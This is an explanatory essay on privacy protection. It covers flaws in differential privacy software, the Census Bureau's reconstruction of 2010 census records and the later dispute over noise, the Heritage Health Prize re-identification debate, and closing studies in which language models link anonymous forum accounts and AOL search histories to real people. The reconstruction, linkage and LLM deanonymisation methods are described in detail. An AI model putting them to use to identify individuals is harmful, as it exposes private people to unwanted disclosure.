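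Casacuberta and colleagues chose their databases to make the fault as large as possible. Real records are easiest to attack when the analyst can apply their own formula to each record before the program adds them up, which many systems don't allow. The team told the libraries' maintainers about the fault 30 days before publishing, and all of them said they were working on repairs. Several repairs needed only small changes. The team had noticed the problem while writing proofs for OpenDP, an open-source library they help to develop.

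### What was Apple's ε?

The Laplace mechanism relies on a data holder who sees the true records. Apple wanted to protect people from Apple itself, so its software adds randomness on each person's device before sending anything. The oldest method of this type is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965. In a common version, each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. If it lands on heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" three-quarters of the time, and anyone else says it a quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

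With this method, a survey of a million people can estimate the number whose true answer is "yes" with a typical error of up to about 870. If a trusted data holder used the Laplace mechanism with the same ε, the typical error would be 1.3.

Apple announced in 2016 that it was using differential privacy but did not say what ε it had chosen. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) reports the values found by reverse-engineering the software. The privacy loss for each item, such as an emoji, was 1 or 2. But a Mac could send several items a day, with a total ε of up to 16 across the four uses Apple had first announced. This limit reset every day, so the total could reach 480 after 30 days.

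According to Francis, Apple replied that it does not connect the items a person sends and that it discards IP addresses. It later published values of ε between 2 and 8. Tang and colleagues had added up everything that a device might send, whereas Apple assumed that nobody could link one day's contributions to the next. That assumption may well be true, but it depends on what Apple does inside its data centres, which outsiders could not check.

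### Testing a claimed ε by attack

The experiment by Casacuberta and colleagues is an audit. The tester runs a program many times on two databases that differ in one record and tries to tell the results apart. If the tester is right in a proportion p of the runs, split evenly between the databases, then ε must be at least ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Three errors in 20,000 runs give a lower bound of about 8.8, or 7.8 after allowing for chance, while the claimed ε was 0.5. A failed audit is strong evidence that the claim is false, but a program that passes may still be vulnerable to a better attack.

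Audits of machine learning used to require training a model hundreds or thousands of times. In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to do an audit with a single training run. The tester makes up many unusual records, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then guesses which records went in.

Audits of differentially private programs have found many faults. In 2025 Georgi Ganev, Meenatchi Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro published an examination of six public programs for PATE-GAN, a popular way to make synthetic data with differential privacy. Three of the programs were written by some of the method's inventors. All six leaked more than they should have, and the team found 17 separate privacy faults. Annamalai and colleagues also audited a common shortcut in training. The usual calculation of ε assumes that the program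 picks a fresh random sample of records for each step, but many programmers shuffle the records and work through them in order because it is faster. With this shortcut, the actual privacy loss was up to four times the reported one.

Companies do this work too. Tumult, which develops differential privacy software, describes in *Tiny bits matter* how it audits its own code and similar projects for rounding faults.

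Mironov compares writing differential privacy software to "implementing one's own cryptography", and most of the faults have close equivalents in encryption, such as Brumley and Boneh's timing attack and the gap Shoup found in OAEP's proof. In both fields, these faults leave the definition intact, and the repair is usually minor. Fixing a rounding fault restores a guarantee that was already proved, whereas Aircloak had to stop analysts from asking certain questions.

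But faults in differential privacy programs are harder to spot than faults in encryption programs. AES has only one correct output for a given key and block of text, so a tester can compare a program's output with published answers. A differentially private program gives random answers, and a faulty one looks much like a correct one until someone runs it thousands of times. Programmers also have to write new code for each kind of analysis, whereas millions of systems can share the same few encryption programs. The dispute over Apple's ε is more like a disagreement about how long a key should be, and doesn't involve an implementation fault.

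### How small should ε be?

Cryptographers generally agree that a 128-bit key is long enough, but there is no such agreement on ε. Dwork calls the choice "a social question" and suggests values such as 0.01 or 0.1, or sometimes about 0.7 or 1.1. Francis reports a consensus that anything below 1 is very safe and that values well above 1 are almost uninformative. The table shows how far an attacker's odds can rise from even.

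| ε | Highest possible probability | Where this value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | One of Dwork's suggestions |
| 0.5 | 62% | The count that included Mr X |
| 1 | 73% | The level below which Francis reports a consensus on safety |
| 2 | 88% | Apple's lowest published value |
| 8 | 99.97% | Apple's highest published value |
| 16 | 99.99999% | Apple's daily total, according to Tang and colleagues |

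A system with a large ε may still be safe. Francis compares its privacy guarantee to a guarantee that a car will travel at least half a mile on a gallon of fuel. The car probably does much better, but the guarantee gives a buyer no reason to think so. Data holders who rely on an ε of 8 therefore trust that real attackers are weaker than the worst case, much as the designers of k-anonymity did. Unlike those designers, though, they can state how much protection they have proved and compare it with that of other systems.

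Halving ε doubles the noise, so people have a strong reason to choose a large value. Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan have proposed a public register where organisations would record the ε they use.

### Records that depend on one another

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, two of the inventors of ℓ-diversity, raised a different problem in 2011. Suppose Bob lives with nine relatives, and if anyone in the household catches a very contagious disease, they all do. An attacker asks how many people at Bob's address have it. The true answer is either 0 or 10. With ε = 0.5, the noise is usually about 3, so an answer of 10.8 leaves the attacker about 99% sure that Bob is ill, although the Laplace mechanism has worked as intended.

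Defenders of the definition can reply that it limits only what Bob's own record adds to an attacker's knowledge. If Bob had refused to take part, the answer would have been 0 or 9, and the attacker would have learned almost as much from his relatives' records. A data holder who wants to protect the household can treat it as one person and add ten times as much noise. This is mathematically correct, and the extra noise would hardly matter in a count for a whole city. But the data holder has to know which records depend on one another. For households, contacts and genetic relatives, that means guessing, much as people who used k-anonymity had to guess which details an attacker could look up.

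Conclusions about whole groups can also harm people. Differential privacy does not stop an insurer from raising a smoker's premiums after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Like Dwork and Smith, Fioretto and colleagues do not count this as a breach of privacy, since the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data. Preventing the harm would mean suppressing the finding or regulating insurers, and laws are better suited to this than the noise that differential privacy adds.

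### Complaints about accuracy

The most common practical objection is that the answers are too inaccurate or too few. Francis tried a Harvard tool with ε = 0.5 on part of a database about Californians. It estimated three tables of counts with errors of about 60 people, or 5% to 10% of most entries. It also estimated two averages, one with an error of 3%. He thought these answers were useful, but they used up the whole privacy budget, so any further query of that data would exceed it. A second tool, which made a private copy of a table with 5,369 rows and 16 columns at ε = 2, replaced every value with an asterisk.

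Jane Bambauer, Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Rathindra Sarathy went further in *Fool's Gold*, a 2014 article for lawyers. They imagined a doctor who asks a hospital database for counts and cannot interpret the noisy replies. They concluded that differential privacy is "either not practicable or not novel".

The statistician and engineer Anand Sarwate replied in a blog post, *An exercise in careful misreading*, that the article judged the whole definition by one method of meeting it, adding noise to each answer. The doctor would also know the distribution of the noise and could calculate how far off the answers were likely to be. Commenters on the post added that the article put noise in the wrong places. For example, an analyst can often break a question with high sensitivity into several with low sensitivity, which need far less noise.

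But Sarwate agreed with what he took to be the article's main point, that differential privacy is probably not the best solution for every problem. One commenter, who claimed to work in medical research, objected that the method protects a patient even from someone who knows the other 99,999,999 records in a file of 100 million. Few real attackers know that much. Like cryptographers, Dwork and her colleagues assumed such a powerful attacker so that nobody has to predict what attackers will know. This caution has almost no downside in encryption, but it makes answers less accurate for a researcher who has many questions about a few thousand patients.

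The objection therefore applies much more to small databases than to large ones. The US Census Bureau, which used differential privacy for the 2020 census, has hundreds of millions of records and can plan years ahead which statistics to publish. Rachel Cummings and Jayshree Sarathy (2024) accept both the praise for differential privacy as a gold standard and the complaints about using it. They call for researchers and practitioners to work together on the gap between the two.

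### Guidelines, but no equivalent of AES

When Francis wrote in 2019, companies could call almost anything differentially private. One of them, Immuta, considered a privacy budget impractical and gave the same noisy answer whenever someone repeated a question. Francis doubted that anyone could prove this method was differentially private, and called for standards on the size of ε, the quality of the proof and the assumptions behind it.

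The nearest official answer is still Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which NIST issued as Special Publication 800-226 after more than a year of consultation. Near and colleagues arrange the questions a buyer should ask in a pyramid, list common ways the mathematics can go wrong in practice, and provide sample code. But the document is advice, and it does not prescribe an algorithm or a value of ε, whereas AES specifies exactly what a programmer should build. NIST acknowledges that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use, and Gary Howarth, a co-author of the guidelines, says there is "no simple answer" on balancing privacy with usefulness. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy* says the guidelines also explore possible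 standards and certification.

NIST had tried something closer to the AES contest in 2018, when it opened a prize challenge for synthetic data. Every AES candidate could encrypt and decrypt correctly, so the hard question was whether rivals could break it. In the synthetic data challenge, by contrast, judges accepted an entry's privacy once they had checked its proof, and entrants competed on accuracy at ε values of 0.1, 1 and 10.

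The contest was a sensible way to find more accurate methods. Ryan McKenna won the final round with a method that adds noise to a selection of small tables, each covering a few columns, and then generates artificial records that fit them. Composition gives the total ε for the tables, and generating the records adds nothing to it because that step uses only the noisy tables. The contest was less informative about safety, particularly at ε = 10, where a valid proof still allows an attacker's confidence in a guess to rise from 50% to 99.995%.

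A proof also could not guarantee that the program matched it. In 2024 Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro audited six programs for making synthetic data, including DPWGAN, a successful entry in the NIST contest. They found that DPWGAN leaked more than its stated ε allowed. Nobody had reported this fault before, and the contest offered rivals no prize for finding it.

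## What happened when the US Census Bureau changed its method after an attack?

The US Census Bureau is the largest institution to have replaced an older method with differential privacy, and it did so after its own researchers broke the older method. In the late 2010s they turned tables from the 2010 census back into individual records and concluded that the protection had failed. The Bureau used a differentially private system for the 2020 census. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned both that system and the method it had replaced.

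### Households that changed places on paper

US law makes it a crime for the Bureau to publish figures that reveal what a particular person told it. The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 308,745,538 people covered by the 2010 census. Many of these statistics described a single census block. About 6.2 million blocks had residents, and some had only one resident.

The Bureau's main protection was swapping, in which a program exchanged the records of some households, especially unusual ones, with those of similar households elsewhere. The only Korean family in a village might swap records with a white family of the same size in another town. Anyone who found a Korean family in a block's figures could not be sure that it lived there.

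Contrary to Kerckhoffs's advice, the Bureau kept the details of its swapping secret, because it feared that outsiders could use them to undo the swaps. As a result, few users knew that the Bureau had altered the figures, according to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023).

The Bureau was much more careful with individual records than with totals. It released only a 10% sample of the records and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It assumed that totals were safer, although Dinur and Nissim had shown in 2003 that anyone with enough accurate totals can reconstruct the records.

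### Turning tables back into people

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the Bureau's attack. John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist when it adopted differential privacy. His team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which contained about 5 billion independent statistics, or roughly 16 for each person. A program then searched for a set of individual records that would produce exactly those totals.

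One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. One table shows exactly one man aged 67 to 69, and another shows exactly one white man aged 67 to 69, so the man in the first table was white. A third table shows that nobody on the block was Hispanic. Combining the tables in this way gives the sex, age band, race and ethnicity of all 16 people, and no other set of records fits them.

An attacker can check whether more than one set of records fits the published tables without seeing any confidential data. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set fits when ages are grouped into 38 bands. Over the whole country, no set that fits could differ from the Bureau's swapped file in more than 20.1% of records.

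The team then compared its reconstruction with the answers people had given. It found that 91.9% of the records matched on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. Only 46.6% matched when the team required the exact age, because the block tables put most adults into age bands.

These records have no names, so the second step was a linkage attack. The team used commercial databases, bought between 2009 and 2011, that listed people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. For each person, it looked for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age and copied the race and ethnicity from it. It matched 166 million people and was right about 68 million of them, or 41%. The commercial data were poor, since only 37% of the entries agreed with the census on where a person lived and how old they were. With accurate addresses and ages, taken from the census itself, the attack matched 268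 million people and was right about 208 million, or 78%.

The Bureau had been releasing earlier versions of these figures since 2019. In the worst case reported at that time, the attack correctly identified about 180 million people, or 58% of the population. Hullman (2021), in *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy*, quotes Abowd describing the results as "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

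### How much was luck?

Many researchers did dispute them. Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, and his colleague David Van Riper compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. Their 2021 paper, *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, provided a control. They filled imaginary blocks with people whose ages and sexes followed the national pattern, then "reconstructed" each block by drawing ages and sexes at random again. They assumed that a guess at someone's race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time, because 78% of people belong to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block.

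On average, 41% of these random records matched on everything, compared with 45% for the Bureau's attack. Francis cites this result in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) and calls the two figures "in the same ballpark". Guessing works well because a large block probably includes a 34-year-old woman, and she is probably the same race as most of her neighbours.

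In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so the Bureau had arbitrarily chosen one. Abowd and colleagues answered by measuring how much the reconstructions differ, which matters more than how many there are. A block of 300 people may have thousands of reconstructions that disagree only about the race of two residents. Abowd and colleagues also criticised Ruggles and Van Riper for letting several random records match the same real person, which inflates the score for guessing.

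Abowd and colleagues nevertheless confirmed the critics' main point. With the commercial data, always guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block was right 45.9% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the attack. The national totals therefore give very little information about how many people the tables exposed.

A fair test must separate what an attacker learns about a place from what they learn from one person's answers. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents said in 2020 that they were white. Anyone can guess that Jane, who lives there, is white, whether or not she filled in the form, so Abowd and colleagues, like Dwork, do not count such a guess as a breach.

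Ideally, the Bureau would remove one person from the data, redo the swapping, tables and attack, and see whether the attacker still got that person right. Doing this for millions of people would take far too much computing, so Abowd and colleagues instead looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block. On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, someone who guesses "white" every time is right about 90% of the residents but wrong about the Asian resident.

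They narrowed this group to people who were also the only person of their sex and age band on the block, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. About 3.4 million people met all these conditions. With accurate addresses and ages, the attack matched 2.4 million of them and was right about 95% of those. Guessing the most common race on the block was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's racial mix was right 20% of the time.

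This answers the criticism that the attack was no better than chance, at least for these people. But the group is small. The attack correctly identified about 2.3 million of them, or 0.7% of the population, and only 560,000 when it used the commercial data. The Bureau also used people's true answers to decide who belonged to the group. An outsider who looked for unusual records in the reconstruction could not assume that 95% of them were right, because some would be households the Bureau had swapped in from elsewhere.

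Ruggles replied to Hullman that a private investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. That is true if the investigator needs exact ages, but not if five-year bands are enough, so the two sides were partly arguing about different questions. EFF's machine had settled the argument over DES by decrypting a message, and everyone could read the result. In the census dispute, outsiders could rebuild the records from public tables, but only the Bureau could check the names against the real answers.

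### Two censuses and a changed sex

Some people may not care whether strangers know their race, which neighbours can often see anyway. Abowd and colleagues say they used race only as an illustration, and that a larger attack might reveal same-sex marriages, adopted children or tenants with more people at home than their lease allows. They did not demonstrate such an attack, because they did not try to reconstruct households.

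Abraham Flaxman and Os Keyes of the University of Washington used a simulated population of Texas to study a more sensitive example, the exposure of transgender children. An attacker who reconstructs two successive censuses could look for a child recorded as a boy in one and as a girl of the right age, at the same address, in the next. Flaxman and Keyes assumed that 0.2% of the 3.1 million children under eight in 2010 were transgender and had a different sex recorded in 2020, and that 23% of these children had not moved. That left 1,424 at risk.

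With no protection in either census, the simulated attack found 657 of these children. Swapping 5% of households in both censuses reduced the number only to 605, while using swapping in 2010 and the new system in 2020 reduced it to 171. The totals depend on the assumptions, but the difference between the methods is quite clear. The risk was plausible, because in 2022 the governor of Texas told child welfare officials to investigate families whose children received gender-affirming treatment.

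### Noise from the nation down to the block

The new system's main program, TopDown, first counts people by characteristics such as race and voting age at each geographic level from the nation to the block, including states, counties and census tracts (neighbourhoods of a few thousand people). It then adds separate random noise to the counts at every level.

TopDown then makes the noisy counts consistent. Starting with the nation, it finds the table of non-negative whole numbers that best fits the noisy national counts. It divides that table among the states, then each state's table among its counties, and so on. Suppose a county has a total of 100, and the noisy counts for its two tracts are 63 and 41, which add up to 104. TopDown might subtract two from each to get 61 and 39. When it reaches the blocks, it writes out artificial individual records, and the Bureau produces all the published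 tables from them.

Measuring each level separately keeps large areas accurate. If the Bureau had added noise only to blocks, a county's total would have contained the combined error of thousands of blocks. The Bureau added no noise to state populations, which determine how many seats each state has in Congress, or to the number of homes on each block.

Each person is counted at every level, so the privacy losses add up. For the tables that states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. It had used 12.2 in test data released in April 2021, but raised ε after users complained about accuracy. The Bureau later published other tables from the same census, which added to the total privacy loss.

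In the worst case, an ε of 19.61 lets an attacker's odds rise from even to more than 300 million to one, so the mathematical guarantee is very weak. Better evidence of protection is that the Bureau's own attack failed. Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 responses and compared it with swapping, again giving the attacker accurate addresses and ages. The first two columns of figures below cover the 3.4 million most vulnerable people. The last two show how many reconstructed records matched real ones on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

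| Method | Vulnerable people matched | Correct when matched | Matching records, blocks of 1–9 people | Matching records, blocks of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | 2.4 million | 95.2% | 74.0% | 91.7% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.2 million | 97.4% | 94.9% | 90.6% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.0 million | 77.9% | 53.0% | 76.4% |
| The 2020 system | 0.7 million | 21.8% | 8.0% | 76.0% |

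Under the 2020 system, the attacker did about as well as someone guessing from the block's racial mix. Swapping the records of half the country's households still left the attacker correct about three-quarters of the people they matched, and it produced statistics that were mostly far less accurate than those from the 2020 system.

Like the evidence Francis wanted for Diffix, this evidence comes from resisting a known attack. A stronger attack might do better, and Abowd and colleagues say theirs was not the strongest possible. But the Bureau published the program's source code, so outsiders can search it for weaknesses in a way they could not with swapping.

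### People in the river

The table also shows that the data became less accurate for small places. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8% of the records match a real person on all five details. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the census put 14 people on a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river.

The noise also introduced a bias. If nobody on a block is over 85, the noisy count may be 2 or −2. TopDown cannot publish −2, so it publishes 0, which makes the average published count too high. The totals for larger areas stay roughly right, so undercounts on crowded blocks must offset the overcounts on sparsely populated ones. The National Conference of State Legislatures found in 2025 that the noise tends to raise rural counts and lower urban ones, according to The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026).

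Errors like these matter less when a user combines many blocks. For areas with at least 500 people, the Bureau aimed to keep the largest racial or ethnic group's share within five percentage points of its share in the original count 95% of the time. But Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that the April 2021 test data undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts. Abowd and colleagues cite later studies that found the final data good enough for redrawing districts.

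When banks moved from DES to AES, they paid for new software and equipment, but customers' balances stayed accurate. City planners have no key to recover the original census figures, so better protection made the figures they used less accurate. Swapping had also distorted the figures, but few people knew. In 2010 Michael Davern and colleagues discovered mistakes in how the Bureau had protected earlier data. They found them only because other sources about the same population did not match it. The Bureau's openness in 2020 made the errors easier to study and to object to.

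### Demographers, Alabama and Congress

Objections began as soon as the Bureau announced the change in 2018. *Implications of Differential Privacy for Census Bureau Data and Scientific Research* (Ruggles, 2018) argued that the new method went far beyond what the law required and could deprive researchers of much of the data they depended on. It was written for a task force that included Jane Bambauer and Muralidhar, who co-wrote *Fool's Gold*. V. Joseph Hotz and colleagues later called for a moratorium on differential privacy, partly because it limits how many statistics the Bureau can publish. Jarmin and colleagues replied that every method that protects people has to limit this.

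In March 2021 Alabama and one of its congressmen, Robert Aderholt, sued to stop the Bureau from using the method for the redistricting data, arguing that states would get deliberately false figures. Sixteen other states supported the suit, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). In June the judges refused to block the release, and Alabama later dropped the case. States across the country then drew their maps with the noisy data.

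America First Legal, a group co-founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the Bureau to publish new 2020 results. It argued that differential privacy had favoured urban, Democratic areas over rural ones, the opposite of what the state legislatures' organisation found. A court ruled that the group had sued too late. The group refiled, and by June 2026 it was challenging a different technique, which the Bureau uses to fill in missing answers. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to add a citizenship question to the census and end the use of differential privacy.

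### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, without waiting for a law, the Commerce Department issued an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), under which "noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product" of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The two agencies must protect people by coarsening their figures, for example by rounding numbers or combining areas, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the Bureau cannot go back to its 2010 method either. The order does not affect data the Bureau has already published.

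The Bureau says the order responds to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in its products, but did not answer a request for examples (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026).

Dwork (2026) attributes the order to politics in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers also signed. Before the order, she writes, the Bureau had planned to use differential privacy in 2030. She quotes a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. Dwork points out that the law requires the Bureau to hide such information.

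She also gives an example in which coarsening fails. Suppose a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide each firm's size, the Bureau publishes only combined figures:

- The brewery and the bottler in the north town have 42 workers between them.
- The county's two bottlers have 37.
- The north town's brewery and the south town's bottler, the only firms with public shareholders, have 55.

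Adding the first and third figures and subtracting the second counts the northern brewery twice and cancels out the bottlers. The result is 42 + 55 − 37 = 60, so the brewery has 30 workers. Although every figure covers two firms, someone can still work out the size of one of them by hand.

The order defines coarsening but does not say how coarse a table must be or how to test whether coarsening protects people. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) noted that the order left most decisions for later, including which products it covers. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing useful tools does not remove the trade-off between privacy and detail.

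The Bureau had already tested withholding data, which the order permits as a last resort. Abowd and colleagues adapted the 1980 census rules for withholding data and found that they would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables used for redistricting. Even so, there was no proof that the rules would stop an attacker from rebuilding the records of unusual people. Without block figures, states cannot draw districts with equal populations. Abowd told NPR that the Bureau would have to completely redesign its plans for the 2030 redistricting data, and that he expected most mapmakers to find heavily coarsened data unusable.

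Bureau leaders told statisticians in August 2026 that they were not discontinuing any products, according to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026). But officials also conceded that the ban would prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). The first effects appeared in the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) reports that the order had delayed the survey indefinitely. The Bureau expects to move the survey fully to permitted methods by 2029.

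No government ever told banks to return to DES, partly because their customers would have seen no benefit. Returning to coarsening gives users of census data figures without random errors, a benefit they can see, although they will get fewer figures. An encryption standard also has many independent users who can keep using it whatever one department decides. The Bureau is part of the Commerce Department, so an order from the Secretary was enough to undo eight years' work.

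The Bureau has not yet chosen a method for 2030. It plans to release a sample of protected data for public comment in mid-2027. Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) reports that the administration proposed a rule in September 2026 that would leave undocumented immigrants out of the count and drop the questions on race and ethnicity. Dropping those questions would remove the answers the Bureau's team reconstructed, but civil rights enforcement and health research depend on them. Wang's *Trump officials revive a bid to alter the U.S. census* (2026) reports that Congress or a new president could reverse such changes in 2029. A new president could also revoke the ban on noise, but would have only about a year before the count to put another system in place.

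## Can a broken data release be repaired?

The Census Bureau's choice of method for 2030 cannot protect the people it counted in 2010, because researchers and companies already have copies of the 2010 tables. The reconstruction attack that Abowd's team ran on those tables works as well now as it did then. Banks could replace DES when it failed, but a data holder can change its method only for future releases.

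### A patch that nobody installs

As Narayanan and colleagues argue, researchers who already have a file gain nothing by replacing it with a safer version. The new version is usually less useful to them, because the repair removes detail. The patients would benefit, but they have no copy to replace and may not know that the file exists.

A repair can help an attacker. Suppose a hospital releases 10,000 records, discovers that 50 of them are easy to identify, and publishes a new version without those 50. Anyone who kept the old file can compare the two and find the records the hospital most wanted to hide. A software patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, but it protects each computer owner who installs it from that flaw.

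Data can remain available long after its publisher withdraws it. In August 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. It took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it. Twenty years later, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave 40 of the search histories to an AI agent that could look things up on the web. They chose histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and excluded people who had searched for their own names. The agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the histories were selected this way, the 25% rate is not an estimate for the whole file. But those ten people's names are now linked to whatever they typed in 2006 about illness, debt or family trouble.

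### Protection that wears out

A data release can also weaken without a new attack. Suppose a file hides each person among 10,000 others who match on every detail that is public at the time. A year later, a new website reveals another detail in the file, which one person in ten shares. The group shrinks to about 1,000. If this happens every year, it shrinks to 100, then 10, and after four years many people have no match left. Real details are correlated, so the groups would probably shrink more slowly, but they cannot grow again.

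*Practical Approaches to Big Data Privacy Over Time* (Altman, Wood and colleagues, 2016) lists features of long-term data that raise privacy risks, including the time between collection and analysis, how long and how often people are observed, and the number of details in each record. Frequent observations are especially revealing. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2013 study of mobile phone records, which gave the antenna nearest to each user at every call or text. Two random points were enough to single out more than half of the users, and four were enough for 95%.

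The age of a file can occasionally help protect the people in it, because people left fewer traces online in the past. But a chronic illness that someone mentions online this year may also appear in a file from ten years ago.

### The Heritage Health Prize

In April 2011 the Heritage Provider Network, a Californian health organisation, offered $3 million for the best prediction of how long patients would spend in hospital. Contestants could download three years of insurance claims for 113,000 patients. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* (El Emam, 2012) describes how El Emam's team prepared the claims, aiming for no more than a 5% chance of identifying a patient. The team removed patients with highly stigmatised conditions, put ages into ten-year bands and the timing of visits into four-week periods, and sorted diagnoses into 45 groups.

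An independent programmer then simulated an attack 10,000 times. Each time, the program picked a Heritage patient and decided at random whether that patient was in the file, since the file covered only a sample. If so, the attacker received the patient's basic details and up to five values for each type of visit information, such as diagnosis or length of stay. The attacker chose at random among the matching records and was right in 0.84% of attempts.

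Heritage's contest organisers had also asked Narayanan to examine the data. In *An Adversarial Analysis of the Reidentifiability of the Heritage Health Prize Dataset* (2011), he objected that El Emam's attacker did not know the order of a patient's visits, although online reviews often reveal it. Narayanan's attacker knew some of a patient's diagnosis codes, the year of each, roughly how many codes the patient had, and the patient's age band and sex. For each number of known codes, he calculated the largest group in which at least half the members were unique. He extended the trend to a population of 10 million and found that the attacker would need seven codes for half the members to be unique. About a quarter of the patients had at least seven codes, and half of those would be unique, or 12.5% of all patients.

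| What the attacker knows about visits | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five values of each detail | 0.84% | Successful attempts on random Heritage patients |
| The same, plus the order of one pair of values | 0.96% | The same |
| The same as the first row, plus which details belong to one claim | 3.67% | The same |
| Up to 15 values of each detail, plus which details belong to one claim | 3.87% | The same |
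| Seven diagnosis codes, with years | 12.5% | Patients in the file who would be unique among 10 million people |

The first four results come from El Emam's team testing its own assumptions, and they suggest that the order of visits mattered very little. Most of the gap comes from how much Narayanan's attacker knew and from the two figures measuring different things. El Emam's figure counts every patient not in the file as a failure for the attacker. If, for example, one Heritage patient in five was in the file, the same attacker would succeed 4.2% of the time against someone known to be there.

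El Emam and Arbuckle call Narayanan's attacker unrealistic because most patients do not know their own diagnosis codes, and they add that someone who knew seven codes would learn little more. Narayanan had conceded much of this, writing that identification would not threaten the privacy of patients whose conditions the attacker already knew, and that large-scale identification was unlikely because too little side information was available. He thought probabilities of identification were largely meaningless, and calculated his own to show how easily they change.

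The two sides also disagree about what the test achieved. El Emam and Arbuckle say that Heritage released the data because Narayanan's attack had failed. Narayanan says he received the data too late to influence the release, and his report is dated 27 May, seven weeks after the contest opened. But El Emam reports that his team removed some doctors' code numbers after Narayanan showed that they could reveal which hospital a patient had used. Both accounts could be partly right if Heritage released the data in stages.

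Another disagreement concerned California's database of hospital stays, which researchers could buy. Narayanan expected that an attacker could easily match most patients to their records using diagnoses and the timing of visits. El Emam's team bought the database and estimated that at most about 1.7% of the records would match correctly. The team did not use the timing of visits, so its estimate doesn't fully test his prediction.

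Neither estimate could account for side information that appeared later. In 2014 the US government published the names and addresses of doctors who treated Medicare patients, with summaries of their services and payments. The data covered 2012, a later year than the contest's claims, but Narayanan and colleagues note that a similar release for the earlier years could have helped an attacker identify doctors in the contest file, and then patients who had reviewed them online. If that had happened, Heritage could not have recalled the file from its contestants.

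### Language models as search parties

In 2011 the free text of online reviews gave patients some protection, because software could not easily extract medical facts from it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now do this cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models can also identify who wrote a text.

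The researchers needed to know the correct matches without identifying anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. In one test, they took users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. In two others, they split a Reddit user's comments in half and treated the halves as separate accounts. A language model summarised each account, and a second program found the most similar candidates by comparing numerical versions of the summaries. A more powerful model then chose the best match or returned no match, and the system gave each answer a confidence score.

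Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of findable people that it found. The table gives recall when the system answered only if it was confident enough to reach 99% precision.

| Test | People to find | Candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with a method adapted from the Netflix attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
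| One Reddit film forum to others | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Almost none |

The low figure for film forums is reassuring for people who write little. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

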